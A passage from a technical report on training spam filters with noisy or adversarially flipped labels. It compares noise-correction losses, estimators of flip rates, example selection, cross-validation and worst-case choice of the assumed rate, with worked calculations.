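Natarajan and colleagues also tested their method with wrong rates. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels at random in six public data sets, then gave the method rates that were off by between 0.1 and 0.4. They divided the accuracy with each wrong setting by the accuracy with the true rates. This ratio fell as the error grew, but it mostly stayed close to 1. Natarajan and colleagues concluded that the method is fairly robust to misstated rates.

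This agrees with the theory for an ideal learner, whose decisions would not change if both assumed rates were wrong by the same amount. But the test does not separate overestimates from underestimates. If no labels are flipped, the assumed rates can only be too high. If 40% are flipped, raising both rates by 0.1 makes 1 − 2µ zero, and the formula no longer works. The flips were also random, so the test does not measure accuracy under attack.

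A comparison in a later paper suggests that the correction is less reliable at high flip rates. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, report results for ordinary logistic regression, which amounts to µ = 0, and for the unbiased logistic loss with rates tuned on noisy validation labels. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the corrected loss was more accurate on six of seven data sets. With 40% flipped, it was more accurate on only four, and on two of the others it was far behind:

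| Data set, 40% of labels flipped | Ordinary logistic regression | Unbiased logistic loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 59.5% | 67.8% |
| Thyroid | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| German | 55.9% | 67.2% |
| Spambase | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Diabetes | 67.6% | 65.9% |
| Image | 76.3% | 63.5% |
| Heart | 73.6% | 57.0% |

The correction amplifies chance errors in the data as µ rises, so losses of 13 and 17 points are plausible. Some of the gains may be less useful than they look, because the first three data sets have classes of unequal size and a classifier can score well by favouring the larger one. Ordinary logistic regression did better on all three when accuracy was averaged over the two classes.

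The comparison may not be fair. The 2018 paper describes all the compared methods as linear, but its figures for the unbiased loss on the six older data sets are identical to those in the 2013 paper, which attributes them to a Gaussian kernel.

### Why a high rate is cautious in some losses only

A user who wants protection from flipped labels would like each label to have less influence. Label smoothing, a common technique in training neural networks, does this in the simplest way. It replaces ℓ(y) with

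(1 − µ) ℓ(y) + µ ℓ(−y).

The smoothed loss is the unbiased loss with a plus sign in place of the minus and without the division by 1 − 2µ. It is not designed to recover the clean loss. If ρ is 10%, the average weight on the wrong label rises from 0.1 without smoothing to 0.18 at µ = 0.1 and 0.34 at µ = 0.3 (own calculation), so the classifier behaves as if the labels were noisier than they are.

Because of the change of sign, a higher µ reduces a label's influence under smoothing but increases it under the unbiased loss. When a label flips, smoothing multiplies the resulting change in a given prediction's loss by 1 − 2µ, while the unbiased loss divides it by 1 − 2µ (own calculation). At µ = 0.45, smoothing shrinks the change to a tenth, and the unbiased loss makes it ten times as large.

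The next table shows how strongly a single label pulls the classifier's score towards that label under the logistic loss. In the "undecided" columns, the classifier gives the observed label a probability of 50%. In the "contradicted" columns, it gives that label only 1%, as it might for obvious spam that a spammer has marked as legitimate. The figures are this report's own calculations.

| Loss | Undecided, µ = 0.1 | Undecided, µ = 0.3 | Contradicted, µ = 0.1 | Contradicted, µ = 0.3 |
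| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Smoothed | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Unbiased | 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Forward | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The effect of raising µ from 2% to 20% as a precaution therefore depends on the loss. Smoothing and the kernel correction make each label count for less, while the unbiased loss increases the pull on an undecided prediction from 1.04 to 1.67 times its ordinary strength. This increase is the same for an attacker's labels as for honest ones. Some losses for training language models on people's preferences use the same formulas, so the same caution applies to them.

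With backward correction, assuming a lower rate is more cautious. Patrini and colleagues note that inverting the table of flip probabilities can cause numerical problems, and they suggest first mixing it with a table that contains no flips, which they call more conservative. With two classes and symmetric noise, an equal mixture lowers an assumed rate of 40% to 20% and reduces the pull on an undecided prediction from 5 times its ordinary strength to 1.67 times (own calculation).

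Extra pull from the labels does harm only if another part of the training objective does not grow with it. With the squared loss, (y − f(x))², and the usual penalty on squared weights, the unbiased correction multiplies every score of a linear or kernel classifier by 1/(1 − 2µ). If the threshold is zero, this changes no decisions at any µ below 0.5 (own calculation). With the logistic loss, the correction does not simply scale the scores, and at a high µ the labels can outweigh the part of the loss that normally limits extreme scores.

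Forward correction and the unbiased loss are designed to recover the same probabilities, but they behave differently during training. With forward correction, a label that contradicts a confident prediction has almost no effect on the network, and a higher µ reduces that effect further. This should help against an attacker who flips the labels of easy examples, as long as the network has already learned to classify them correctly. At the start of training, before the network makes confident predictions, flipped labels affect it as much as correct ones. The same mechanism slows learning from correct labels that contradict the network's predictions, such as those on a new kind of spam that looks like ordinary mail.

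### When the exact rate is not enough

Patrini and colleagues proved that forward correction with the true flip probabilities leads to the same classifier as clean labels would, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. In their experiments, forward correction did better than backward correction, and they saw estimating the flip probabilities as the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness. Many later researchers have also blamed poor estimates for disappointing results.

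Feng and colleagues tested this explanation by giving forward correction the exact probabilities. They trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, for 800 passes through the data instead of their usual 120. Accuracy on clean test images rose to an early peak, higher than that of uncorrected training, then fell, and by the end was no better than without correction.

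The cause is that a large network can memorise each training label, and the corrected loss does not prevent this. With two classes and symmetric noise, the loss of a message labelled spam is −log(µ + (1 − 2µ)p), where p is the probability the network gives to spam. This is lowest at p = 1 for every µ below 0.5, whether µ is right, too high or too low (own calculation). A network that can fit each message separately therefore reaches the lowest loss by repeating every label, including the wrong ones. The correction works as intended only if the network has to give similar messages similar probabilities, so that right and wrong labels are averaged.

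Feng and colleagues derived the same result for symmetric noise with any number of classes. Their proof assumes a training set that contains every possible input exactly once, which no real data set does, so it explains the direction of the decline better than its size. With three or more classes and class-dependent noise, the memorised answer can differ from the observed label. In one of their examples, a network trained on an input labelled "dog" learns to predict "bird", because birds receive the label "dog" more often than dogs do.

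If memorisation is the cause, the correction should still help when the network is less able to memorise. Feng and colleagues tested this by training only a linear classifier on top of an encoder (a network that turns images into features) that had learned from unlabelled images. Forward correction with the noise probabilities made the classifier clearly more accurate than training without it, especially at high noise, and made its predicted probabilities more reliable at every noise level.

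Two further versions added Mixup, a technique that trains on blends of pairs of examples. They differed in whether the encoder stayed fixed or continued to learn. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise they scored:

| Labels flipped | Fixed encoder | Encoder that keeps learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 88.1% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| 80% | 85.6% | 78.5% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 68.5% |

The fixed encoder lost 7.5 points at the lowest noise level and gained 14 at the highest. Its features also have to suit the task. On Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs of which an estimated 38.5% are mislabelled, the fixed encoder reached only 61.9% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training and 72.2% when the encoder kept learning. For a large network, how long to train and which parts to train can therefore matter more than the accuracy of µ.

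### Discarding the assumed share of examples

Other methods leave the loss unchanged but ignore the share µ of training examples with the highest loss, which look mislabelled. *Robust Learning by Self-Transition for Handling Noisy Labels* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that select examples by loss. Co-teaching trains two networks at once, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to learn from. Trimmed-loss training alternates between selecting a fraction of the examples with low loss and retraining on them. Both rely on the fact that neural networks tend to learn simple, general patterns before they memorise exceptions, including wrong labels.

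Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are mislabelled and the method ranks them all perfectly. At µ = 0.05, it drops 500 of the mislabelled examples and keeps the other 500, which make up 5.3% of the remaining data. At µ = 0.3, it drops all 1,000 and also 2,000 correctly labelled examples (own calculation).

A related formula holds even if the ranking is poor. Let P be the share of kept examples that are correctly labelled, and R the share of all correctly labelled examples that the method keeps. Then P/R = (1 − ρ)/(1 − µ) (own calculation). With ρ = 0.1 and µ = 0.3, R cannot exceed 78%. With the same ρ and µ = 0.05, P cannot exceed 94.7%. Raising µ can make the kept labels cleaner, but it lowers the limit on how many correctly labelled examples the method can keep.

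The 2,000 good examples lost out of 9,000 are the ones with the highest losses, so unusual and difficult examples go first. Losing a random 2,000 would do little harm. If only 100 of the 10,000 messages are of some new kind, they contribute little to the total loss, so the network fits the common kinds first and the new messages still have high losses when the method selects examples. Once they are dropped, the network learns nothing from them, so their losses stay high and the next selection drops them again. Song and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias in favour of the examples selected at the beginning. If the filter ends up misclassifying every message of the new kind, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, which an engineer could easily overlook.

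Song and colleagues also warn that discarding hard examples with correct labels hurts a network's performance on new data. The problem is worse with real-world and class-dependent noise, where the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples overlap closely. On such data, even a method with µ = ρ drops some correct labels and keeps as many wrong ones.

An attacker can reverse the loss ranking for some kinds of message, giving correct labels higher losses than wrong ones. In the earlier majority-vote example, an attacker with 1,000 flips overturned 19 of the 100 kinds by changing 51 labels in each. The filter's predictions for those kinds now match the wrong labels, and the 49 correct labels left in each have high losses. A method that knows the exact share of wrong labels, 10%, will drop 1,000 examples, including all 931 correct labels in the 19 kinds but only 31 wrong ones, which the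 attacker had left over and used in a twentieth kind (own calculation). The filter still gets 19% of the mail wrong, and the correct labels that could have exposed the mistake are gone. A higher µ would not help, because the remaining 969 wrong labels all match the filter's predictions.

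## Why the training data do not reveal the rate

In that example, the method used the true mislabelling rate, which was exactly 10%. A mail service doesn't know its rate and may be unable to determine it from the training data, even with an unlimited number of labelled messages.

### Many rates fit the same labels

Suppose a service sorts its mail into kinds that its filter cannot divide any further. Users mark 90% of the messages as spam in half of the kinds and 10% in the other half. One explanation is that each kind is entirely spam or entirely legitimate, and 10% of the labels are random errors. Another is that every label is right and each kind is mixed, with 90% spam in the first half of the kinds and 10% in the second.

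Rates in between fit the data equally well. If a share q of the messages of one kind are labelled spam, and the noise is symmetric with flip rate ρ, the formula behind forward correction gives the true share of spam as p = (q − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ). The table shows the true shares that would produce the observed labels at several flip rates (own calculation).

| True flip rate ρ | True share in kinds marked as spam 90% of the time | True share in kinds marked as spam 10% of the time |
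| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 12% | 102.6% (impossible) | −2.6% (impossible) |

The labels rule out a rate of 12% but no rate from 0 to 10%. More messages would not narrow this range, because the example already treats the frequencies as exactly known. Adding kinds of message with spam-label frequencies between 10% and 90% would not narrow it either. The labels set only an upper limit on ρ, and that limit is the lowest frequency of either label, "spam" or "not spam", in any kind of message.

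Even this limit depends on assuming that most labels are right. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, point out that swapping the two classes turns any solution into another one, which in this example would have at least 90% of the labels wrong. Class-dependent noise allows more solutions, because ρ₊ and ρ₋ can then each take any value from 0 to 10% (own calculation). *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) likewise concludes from a two-class case that the data do not determine the noise rates without further assumptions about structure.

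An upper limit can still be useful. If users mark some kind of obvious spam correctly 98% of the time, symmetric random flips can affect at most 2% of the labels. That would rule out setting µ to 20% as an estimate, but not as a precaution.

### Assuming that some cases are certain

To get from an upper limit to an estimate, researchers assume that some examples, called *anchor points*, certainly belong to one class. Every contrary label at an anchor point is an error, so the frequency of contrary labels there equals the flip rate for that class. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that searching for anchor points is the most common way to estimate flip rates.

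Blanchard and colleagues use a weaker condition, *mutual irreducibility*, which requires that neither class be a mixture containing some share of the other. Equivalently, the true probability of spam must get arbitrarily close to 0 for some messages and to 1 for others. Two bell curves of equal width satisfy this even though no point is certain to belong to either class, because the odds grow more extreme without limit towards the ends.

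The assumption of mutual irreducibility fails when the two classes follow bell curves of different widths. Suppose a single feature describes each message, spam has twice the standard deviation of legitimate mail, the classes are equally large, and their centres lie two standard deviations of the narrower class apart. Every message then has at least a 20% chance of being spam. Even if all the labels are correct, a user who relies on the assumption will conclude that 20% of legitimate mail is labelled as spam. With the centres four standard deviations apart, this false estimate is about 3% (own calculation).

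Blanchard and colleagues proved that, for any two distinct groups of labelled data, exactly one solution satisfies mutual irreducibility, as long as most labels are right on average. This solution, which they call *maximal denoising*, has the largest total noise and makes the two true classes as different as possible. It is the row with ρ = 10% in the table above. An estimate based on it is therefore the largest rate compatible with the data. The estimate equals ρ if the task has clear-cut cases of both classes, and is too high otherwise.

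They also argue that this choice is the only reasonable one for a general rule. Any rule must pick the maximal solution if it works for every pair of distinct groups, treats the classes alike, gives answers that don't jump when the noise changes slightly, and recovers those answers after a little more noise is added. These requirements are sensible, but a data set can still have mixed kinds and perfect labels, and the rule will get it wrong.

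Most results in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a chapter on the theory, depend on the stronger assumption of *realizability*, which means that some classifier in the permitted set would get every label right if there were no noise. Any training label that disagrees with this classifier is then wrong. One result in the chapter requires the learner to know only an upper limit on the noise rate, which a separate set of examples can supply.

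### From labels to an estimate

Blanchard and colleagues turned maximal denoising into a working estimator. Suppose some region of the data contains 20% of the messages marked legitimate but only 2% of those marked spam. At most a tenth of the messages marked spam can then be a random sample of those marked legitimate, because a larger sample would have put more than 2% into the region. The estimator looks for the region with the smallest such ratio:

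1. Split the examples with each label into 20% for training and 80% for measurement.
2. Train a classifier on the first part, using the noisy labels, to estimate how likely each example is to carry a spam label.
3. Move the classifier's threshold step by step. Each position marks off a region, and the second part of the data shows what share of each group falls into it. Add a statistical margin for chance.
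4. Keep the smallest ratio, and repeat the search with the two groups exchanged. This gives two ratios, r₀ for the examples marked 0 and r₁ for those marked 1.
5. Compute the share of wrong labels among examples marked 0 as r₀(1 − r₁)/(1 − r₀r₁), and among those marked 1 as r₁(1 − r₀)/(1 − r₀r₁).

They compared it with a simpler method that takes the 1st and 99th percentiles of the estimated label frequencies as the lowest and highest values and calculates the shares from them. One test used artificial waveforms from two overlapping classes, with 1,000 examples of each label. The other used handwritten 3s and 8s, with 2,000 of each. Each cell gives the share of wrong labels in the first group and then in the second.

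| Data | True shares | Smallest-ratio estimate | Percentile estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waveforms | 10%, 25% | 9.8%, 27.9% | 19.2%, 13.9% |
| Waveforms | 15%, 5% | 14.4%, 5.9% | 3.7%, 8.3% |
| Digits | 10%, 25% | 13.3%, 25.7% | 10.7%, 5.6% |
| Digits | 15%, 5% | 16.3%, 6.0% | 1.9%, 4.8% |

The smallest-ratio estimates were off by 1.4 percentage points on average and the percentile estimates by 8.5 (own calculation). Six of the eight smallest-ratio estimates were too high, as one might expect from a method designed to find an upper limit. Other researchers had reported better results for the percentile approach with different models, and Blanchard and colleagues did not resolve the discrepancy.

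The researchers knew the true noise rates in these tests because they had added the noise themselves. In a real application, telling neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector, they didn't know the true rates and could check only that their estimates of 1.0% and 6.4% agreed with what physicists would expect.

De Juan and colleagues address a weakness of anchor points. The usual method picks the example with the highest predicted probability of a given label and reads the flip rates from the model's output for that one example. Any error in that output becomes an error in the estimate. In the worst case, such errors shrink very slowly as data accumulate. With ten features and label probabilities of moderate smoothness (1 in their formula), halving the error takes 4,096 times as many examples (own calculation).

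Their method uses a group of examples instead. For each class, it chooses a classifier that accepts at least a fixed share of the data, with as few accepted examples as possible carrying another label. The user then counts how many accepted examples carry another label. Halving the chance error now takes only four times as many accepted examples. With two classes and 500 accepted examples, their guarantee at 95% confidence allows for a chance error of 12 percentage points, but at a flip rate of 10% the typical error from counting would be only about 1.3 points (own calculation).

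An accepted group rarely contains only one class. If 2% of the messages in a group accepted as spam are really legitimate and 10% of all labels flip, 11.6% of the group's labels will be "not spam", and the estimate will be 1.6 points too high (own calculation). Accepting fewer examples can make the group purer but leaves fewer labels to count. If no part of the data is pure, some bias remains however large the data set is. In the example of mixed kinds, the method would give a flip rate of 10% even though every label is correct.

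Estimates based on training losses have the same problem. The 2021 example-selection method by Song and colleagues fits two bell curves to the losses and takes the share of examples under the higher-loss curve as the noise rate. In the example, a network that has learned the label frequencies has a loss of 0.11 on 90% of the messages and 2.30 on the other 10%. These losses are the same whether the 10% are errors or correctly labelled exceptions (own calculation).

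### Several labels for the same message

Having a second person label the same messages can distinguish errors from exceptions. If every label is right, the two people never disagree, even when similar messages have different correct labels. If each label independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, they disagree on 18% of messages (own calculation).

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, allow each annotator to have a different error rate for each class. Labels from one annotator, or from two without further information, are then generally not enough to determine these rates. They show that two annotators are enough if a classifier's scores divide the examples into two groups with different true shares of positive cases. The six unknowns are the four error rates and the two true shares. The labels provide six measurements, because in each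 group one can count how often each annotator answers "positive" and how often both do. These determine the unknowns if both annotators do better than chance and their errors are independent once the true label and the score are known. With three or more informative annotators, the method can work without the score groups.

This approach looks promising for honest mistakes in a mail service, which often has many reports on copies of the same message. But the errors may not be independent, and a wrong label looks reliable when many reports agree on it. A convincing fake invoice can fool many users at once, and accounts that belong to one attacker will all give the same wrong label.

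### A flipped region that looks clean

Suppose a spammer flips every label in a small region that holds 2% of the data, such as all 200 reports on one type of fake invoice in a set of 10,000. All other labels are correct, and every message is clearly spam or clearly legitimate. The true flip rate is 2%, but the training labels within each kind of message agree perfectly. Given enough data, every estimator described above that uses one label per message would therefore estimate ρ to be zero.

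A better estimator would not help. Suppose that at a second service the 200 messages really are legitimate invoices and nobody has flipped any labels. Its training data are identical to the first service's, so any procedure that uses only these data must produce the same estimate for both, even though the true rate is 2% at the first and zero at the second. It must also train the same filter for both. If that filter blocks all 200 messages, it makes no errors at the first service and misclassifies 2% of the mail at the second. If it lets them through, the reverse happens (own calculation).

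Theorists call this way of proving limits the method of induced distributions, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* applies it to malicious noise that can corrupt whole examples. The chapter also shows that malicious label noise is statistically no harder than random flips for a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the training labels, which seems to suggest the opposite. But models of malicious label noise usually let chance decide which examples the adversary may relabel, whereas the spammer in the example chooses which ones to mislabel. In the usual model, with a 2% chance for each example, the adversary could change only about four of the 200 reports and would be heavily outvoted.

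A spammer who cannot change all the reports leaves some evidence, but not proof of an attack. If the spammer flips 102 of the 200 labels, the region has 51% "not spam" labels and 49% "spam" labels. Honest disagreement over a shop's newsletter could produce the same split. An engineer might also notice that the region lies among messages with the opposite label, but this happens in real mail too, because a genuine invoice resembles a fake one. To distinguish an attack from honest labelling, the service needs information from outside these labels, such as which accounts sent the reports or a set of trusted data.

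### Choosing µ by cross-validation

An engineer who needs the filter to work but doesn't need to know ρ could try cross-validation, keeping the µ whose filter does best on held-back labels. Whether this works depends on what kind of errors those labels contain.

**Symmetric flips.** A correct prediction agrees with the observed label with probability 1 − ρ, and a wrong prediction agrees with it with probability ρ. The observed accuracy is therefore

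ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · accuracy on correct labels.

Measured accuracy rises with true accuracy for any mislabelling rate ρ below 0.5, so the better filter still ranks first, but the gaps between filters shrink. At ρ = 0.2, filters with true accuracies of 95% and 90% have measured accuracies of 77% and 74%.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a related result for class-dependent noise with any number of classes. If a perfect classifier is among the candidates, and examples of each class keep their correct label more often than they receive any particular wrong one, the perfect classifier also has the highest accuracy on noisy labels. They calculated that with 1,000 held-back examples, there is a 99% probability that the true accuracy on noisy labels is at most 4.8 percentage points below the measured accuracy.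 They called a noisy validation set of this kind reliable, and using one to choose networks improved many existing methods in their experiments.

For close decisions, 1,000 examples may be too few. The 3-point gap between 77% and 74% is smaller than the margin of 4.8 points. By the same formula, reducing the margin to 1.5 points, half the gap, would take about 10,200 examples, or about 3,700 if the held-back labels were correct (own calculation). Comparing the two filters message by message could take fewer.

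The theorem also does not guarantee that accuracy on noisy labels ranks imperfect filters correctly. Suppose half of the mail is spam, 40% of the spam is labelled "not spam", and all legitimate mail is labelled correctly. One filter misses 20% of spam and blocks no legitimate mail. Another misses 2% of spam and blocks 6% of legitimate mail. Their true accuracies are 90% and 96%, but they score 78% and 76.8% on the noisy labels (own calculation), so cross-validation picks the worse filter.

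Measuring how well the predicted probabilities fit the held-back labels brings back the identification problem. With forward correction, the network's converted output can match frequencies of 10% and 90% exactly for any µ from 0 to 0.1. Given enough data, all these values of µ fit the held-back labels equally well, and only values above 0.1 fit worse (own calculation).

If an attacker has already changed some training labels, a random split puts some of the changed labels into the held-back data. In the example with 200 flipped reports, a filter that repeats the spammer's labels scores 100% on the held-back data but is only 98% accurate on the true labels, while a filter that resists them scores 98% but is 100% accurate. Cross-validation therefore counts resistance to the attack as error, and an engineer who relies on it will reject any µ that protects the filter.

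A filter that makes errors can agree with more of the training labels than a perfect filter does, even when many of the labels are still correct. In the earlier example of 100 kinds, the majority-vote filter gets 19% of the mail wrong but agrees with 90.4% of the labels, while a perfect filter agrees with 90.0% (own calculation).

When the training data are clean and an attack comes only later, the held-back labels are correct and cross-validation gives a sound measure of accuracy without attack. With the invented accuracies from the start, the engineer sees that a higher assumed rate loses 2 points without attack, but not that it gains 11 points under attack, because no attack has happened yet. More clean data would only make 2% look like a more certain choice.

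Biggio, Nelson and Laskov objected in their 2011 paper on support vector machines that tuning µ on the training data assumes a stationary distribution, meaning that future data will follow the same pattern. The repeated campaigns against Gmail's filter show that this objection is sound for a filter that keeps learning from new reports. Spammers can also respond to the filter itself, so a µ that suits one campaign may not suit the next.

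The objection has less force for a data set that researchers collect once and then lock away, because nobody can flip those labels later and any attack must already be in the data. Tuning works if the only errors are symmetric random flips, but it can fail if the data already contain an attack, even when nothing changes over time. For example, a spammer who flips the same share of the same reports every month produces a stationary distribution, and cross-validation will favour the filter that the spammer has fooled.

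## Setting the rate for the worst case

An engineer who cannot learn ρ from the training data can still decide how large an attack the filter should withstand. The *worst-case choice*, also called minimax, starts from an upper limit on the share of wrong labels. For each setting, the engineer works out the worst result that any contamination within the limit could cause, then picks the setting whose worst result is best. With the invented accuracies from the start and an attack budget of 10%, the worst-case choice is µ = 20%, which gives 90% accuracy under attack instead of 79%. The choice does not depend on how likely an attack is, but the limit has to be set separately.

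### Outlier rules as insurance

Statisticians faced the same choice with measurements long before spam filters existed. A chemist who repeats a measurement several times may find one reading far from the rest and want to discard it. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, compared a routine rule for doing so to a householder's fire insurance policy. The householder asks what the premium is, how much protection the policy gives, and how much danger of fire there really is. For a rejection rule, Anscombe defined the premium as the percentage increase in the variance of the final estimate when every reading is good, and the protection as the reduction in its squared error when some readings are bad.

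His figures for large samples with a known spread show that this protection can require only a small premium. For a premium of 1%, the chemist rejects readings more than 3.37 standard deviations from the mean, and for 2%, those beyond 3.14. The 1% rule works well against a single bad reading that is off by at least 5.4 standard deviations, and the 2% rule lowers this to 5.1, so doubling the premium adds little protection. An astronomer's handbook rule from 1884 used the same cut-off as the 1% rule because it would discard only about one good reading in a thousand.

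Anscombe thought a householder who knows fires happen need not worry much about how often, provided the premium is moderate and the protection good. Applied to labels, this would mean that an engineer can choose µ without a good estimate of ρ. But a low premium doesn't guarantee useful protection. With only three readings and an unknown spread, a rule with a 2% premium rejects an extreme reading only if it lies more than 82 times as far from the middle one as the other extreme does. Anscombe called this rule "utterly useless and absurd".

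He also assumed that an error in one reading does not affect neighbouring readings and does not depend on what that reading would otherwise have been. Both assumptions are reasonable for a chemist's blunders, but an attacker would violate both.

### The cut-off for a given contamination

In the 1960s the statistician Peter Huber calculated the best way to estimate the centre of a set of readings in the worst case. He assumed that a share 1 − µ of the readings follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the remaining share µ can follow any symmetric pattern. A few readings far enough out can then make the variance of the plain average arbitrarily large. Huber's best estimator treats readings within a distance k of the centre as the average does, but gives any reading further out only as much influence as one exactly k away.

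The cut-off k depends only on µ. It is the solution of

2g(k)/k − 2G(−k) = µ/(1 − µ),

where g is the height of the normal curve and G(−k) is the probability of a value below −k. The table gives the cut-off for several assumed rates and the variance that results, relative to the plain average of clean readings (own calculation).

| Assumed rate µ | Cut-off k | Variance on clean data | Worst variance if a share µ is bad |
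| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.95 | 1.012 | 1.07 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 1.047 | 1.26 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 1.081 | 1.49 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 1.139 | 2.05 |

At µ = 10%, the premium is 8.1%, so the user needs 8.1% more clean readings to reach the same precision. If 10% of the readings are bad but the user assumed 1%, the worst-case variance is 1.64 instead of 1.49 (own calculation). Raising µ from 1% to 10% therefore adds 0.07 to the variance when all the readings are good and lowers the worst-case variance by 0.15 when 10% are bad.

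A user who has no idea how much contamination there is can also choose a single compromise setting. In *The costs of not knowing the radius*, Rieder, Kohl and Ruckdeschel (2001) calculated how much the worst-case risk rises when an estimator is tuned for the wrong amount. For estimating a centre, the best compromise is never more than 18.1% worse than the setting tuned for the right amount. The most protective estimator can be 57.1% worse, which is the median's extra variance on clean normal data (own calculation). For estimating a spread, the corresponding figures are 50.5% and 172.1%.

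With 100 readings, the compromise corresponded to an assumed contamination of only 5% to 6%. In most of the models that Rieder and colleagues studied, a rough idea of the true amount was enough to keep the increase below 12.5%. These results are encouraging for anyone who has to guess µ, but they concern measurements. The classifier losses in the earlier sections can be much more sensitive to a wrong rate.

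Huber's calculation assumes symmetric contamination, so it also leaves out an obvious attack, pushing all the false readings to the same side. *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location* (Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar, 2001) follows a similar approach but allows one-sided contamination, so its estimators have to limit bias as well as variance. More data reduce variance but not bias. If 10% of the readings lie far out on one side, they shift the median by 0.14 standard deviations, whether there are a hundred readings or a million (own calculation).

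### An upper limit on random flips

Random label flips cause no such permanent shift as long as ρ is below one half. If some candidate filter would classify every message correctly, knowing an upper limit b on ρ, with b below one half, is enough to find a good filter, as in the earlier result from *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*.

The learner picks the filter that disagrees with the fewest training labels. To see how many labels it needs, compare the perfect filter with one that is wrong about a share e of the mail. As in cross-validation, symmetric flips shrink the measured gap between the two by a factor of 1 − 2ρ, so the perfect filter leads by e(1 − 2ρ) on average, which is at least e(1 − 2b). The sample must be large enough that chance cannot wipe out this lead. For N candidate filters and a permitted failure probability of δ, a standard bound on chance errors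 gives a sufficient number of labels (own derivation):

2 · ln(N/δ) / [e(1 − 2b)]².

With 1,000 candidates, e = 5% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 12,400 labels at b = 0.1 and 198,000 at b = 0.4. These are 1.56 and 25 times the number required at b = 0. The guarantee for the unbiased loss grows by the same factors, but here b affects only the number of labels the service collects, not the training. If ρ is really 2% and the service assumes 40%, it collects 23 times as many labels as it would with a limit of 2%, but the extra labels do not make its filter less accurate.

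The service can search for b, because under these assumptions the disagreement rate of the best candidate is close to ρ. It can start with b = 1/4 and collect enough labels to measure every candidate's disagreement rate to within 1/8. If the lowest measured rate plus this margin is below b, the search ends. Otherwise the service moves b halfway to 1/2, halves the margin, and collects about four times as many labels for the next attempt. For ρ = 10%, the search ends no later than the second round, where b = 3/8 (own derivation).

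All this depends on a perfect filter being among the candidates and on the flips being random. If no candidate is perfect, the lowest disagreement rate reflects both the wrong labels and the best filter's own errors. If the spammer relabels all 200 reports on a fake invoice, the flips aren't random, and some filter will agree with every label, so the search would stop at its first attempt.

### Errors that no setting can rule out

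Caramanis and Mannor, in *Learning in the Limit with Adversarial Disturbances*, studied a learner with unlimited data whose opponent may choose which labels to flip, up to a fixed share µ of the data. The learner knows µ and picks the strategy with the lowest worst-case error. They point out that without such a limit a worst-case learner can learn nothing, since the labels it sees would be consistent with any truth. They also mention that one can treat the limit as a design parameter, which means reading µ as a degree of caution.

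One of their examples has two candidate classifiers for points spread evenly between −5 and 5. One marks everything from 0 upwards as positive and the other everything from 1 upwards, so they disagree only between 0 and 1, on a tenth of the data. If the attacker can flip less than 5% of the labels, the majority label in that range identifies the right classifier. If the attacker can flip 10%, every label in the range may have been changed, so those labels carry no information. The learner can then do no better than guess at random, with an average error of 5%.

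The learner must toss the coin even if nobody has touched the labels, because it cannot rule out tampering. The accuracy lost without an attack therefore changes abruptly with the assumed budget. The middle row of the table extends the example to 7% (own calculation).

| Assumed budget | Average error, untouched labels | Average error, worst attack within the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
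| 7% | 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

A learner that follows the majority of labels makes no errors on untouched data and 10% errors after an attack that flips just over half of the disputed stretch. Assuming a mislabelling rate of 7% halves that error without reducing accuracy on untouched data, because an attack of that size could not have produced the untouched labels. Assuming 10% gives no further protection against a 7% attack and lowers accuracy without attack by five points. It does help if the attacker can actually flip 10% of the labels, because relabelling the whole stretch would then cause a 10% error in a learner that assumed 7%.

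Caramanis and Mannor show that, in general, the attacker can cause an error of up to twice the budget. The error can't be higher because the true classifier and any classifier the learner would still consider each disagree with at most the budgeted share of the labels, so they differ from each other on at most twice that share. The attack on the majority-vote filter came close to this limit, causing an error of 19% with a budget of 10%.

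How much error remains depends on what exactly the attacker controls. For a learner that has to commit to one classifier, with unlimited data and a perfect classifier among the candidates, a rate of 10% leads to very different limits (own derivation):

| What happens to 10% of the examples | Error that the learner cannot rule out |
| --- | --- |
| Labels flip at random | 0% |
| Chance selects examples and the attacker may relabel them | 0% |
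| Chance selects examples and the attacker may replace them entirely | 11.1% |
| The attacker selects examples and relabels them | 20% |

In the third row, the attacker uses the replacements to add contrary examples to a region where two classifiers disagree. The region becomes ambiguous if the replacements, a share ρ of the data, are as numerous as the genuine examples left there. The largest region for which this works has a share of ρ/(1 − ρ). In a one-sentence summary of earlier theory, Xiao and colleagues give ρ/(1 − ρ) as a lower limit on error under "stochastic" noise and 2ρ under adversarial noise. The first formula fits the replacement of whole examples, but it cannot apply to independent random flips, whose effect disappears with enough data.

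No value of µ removes the limits in the last two rows. A service can lower them only by limiting what the attacker controls.

### Certificates from added noise

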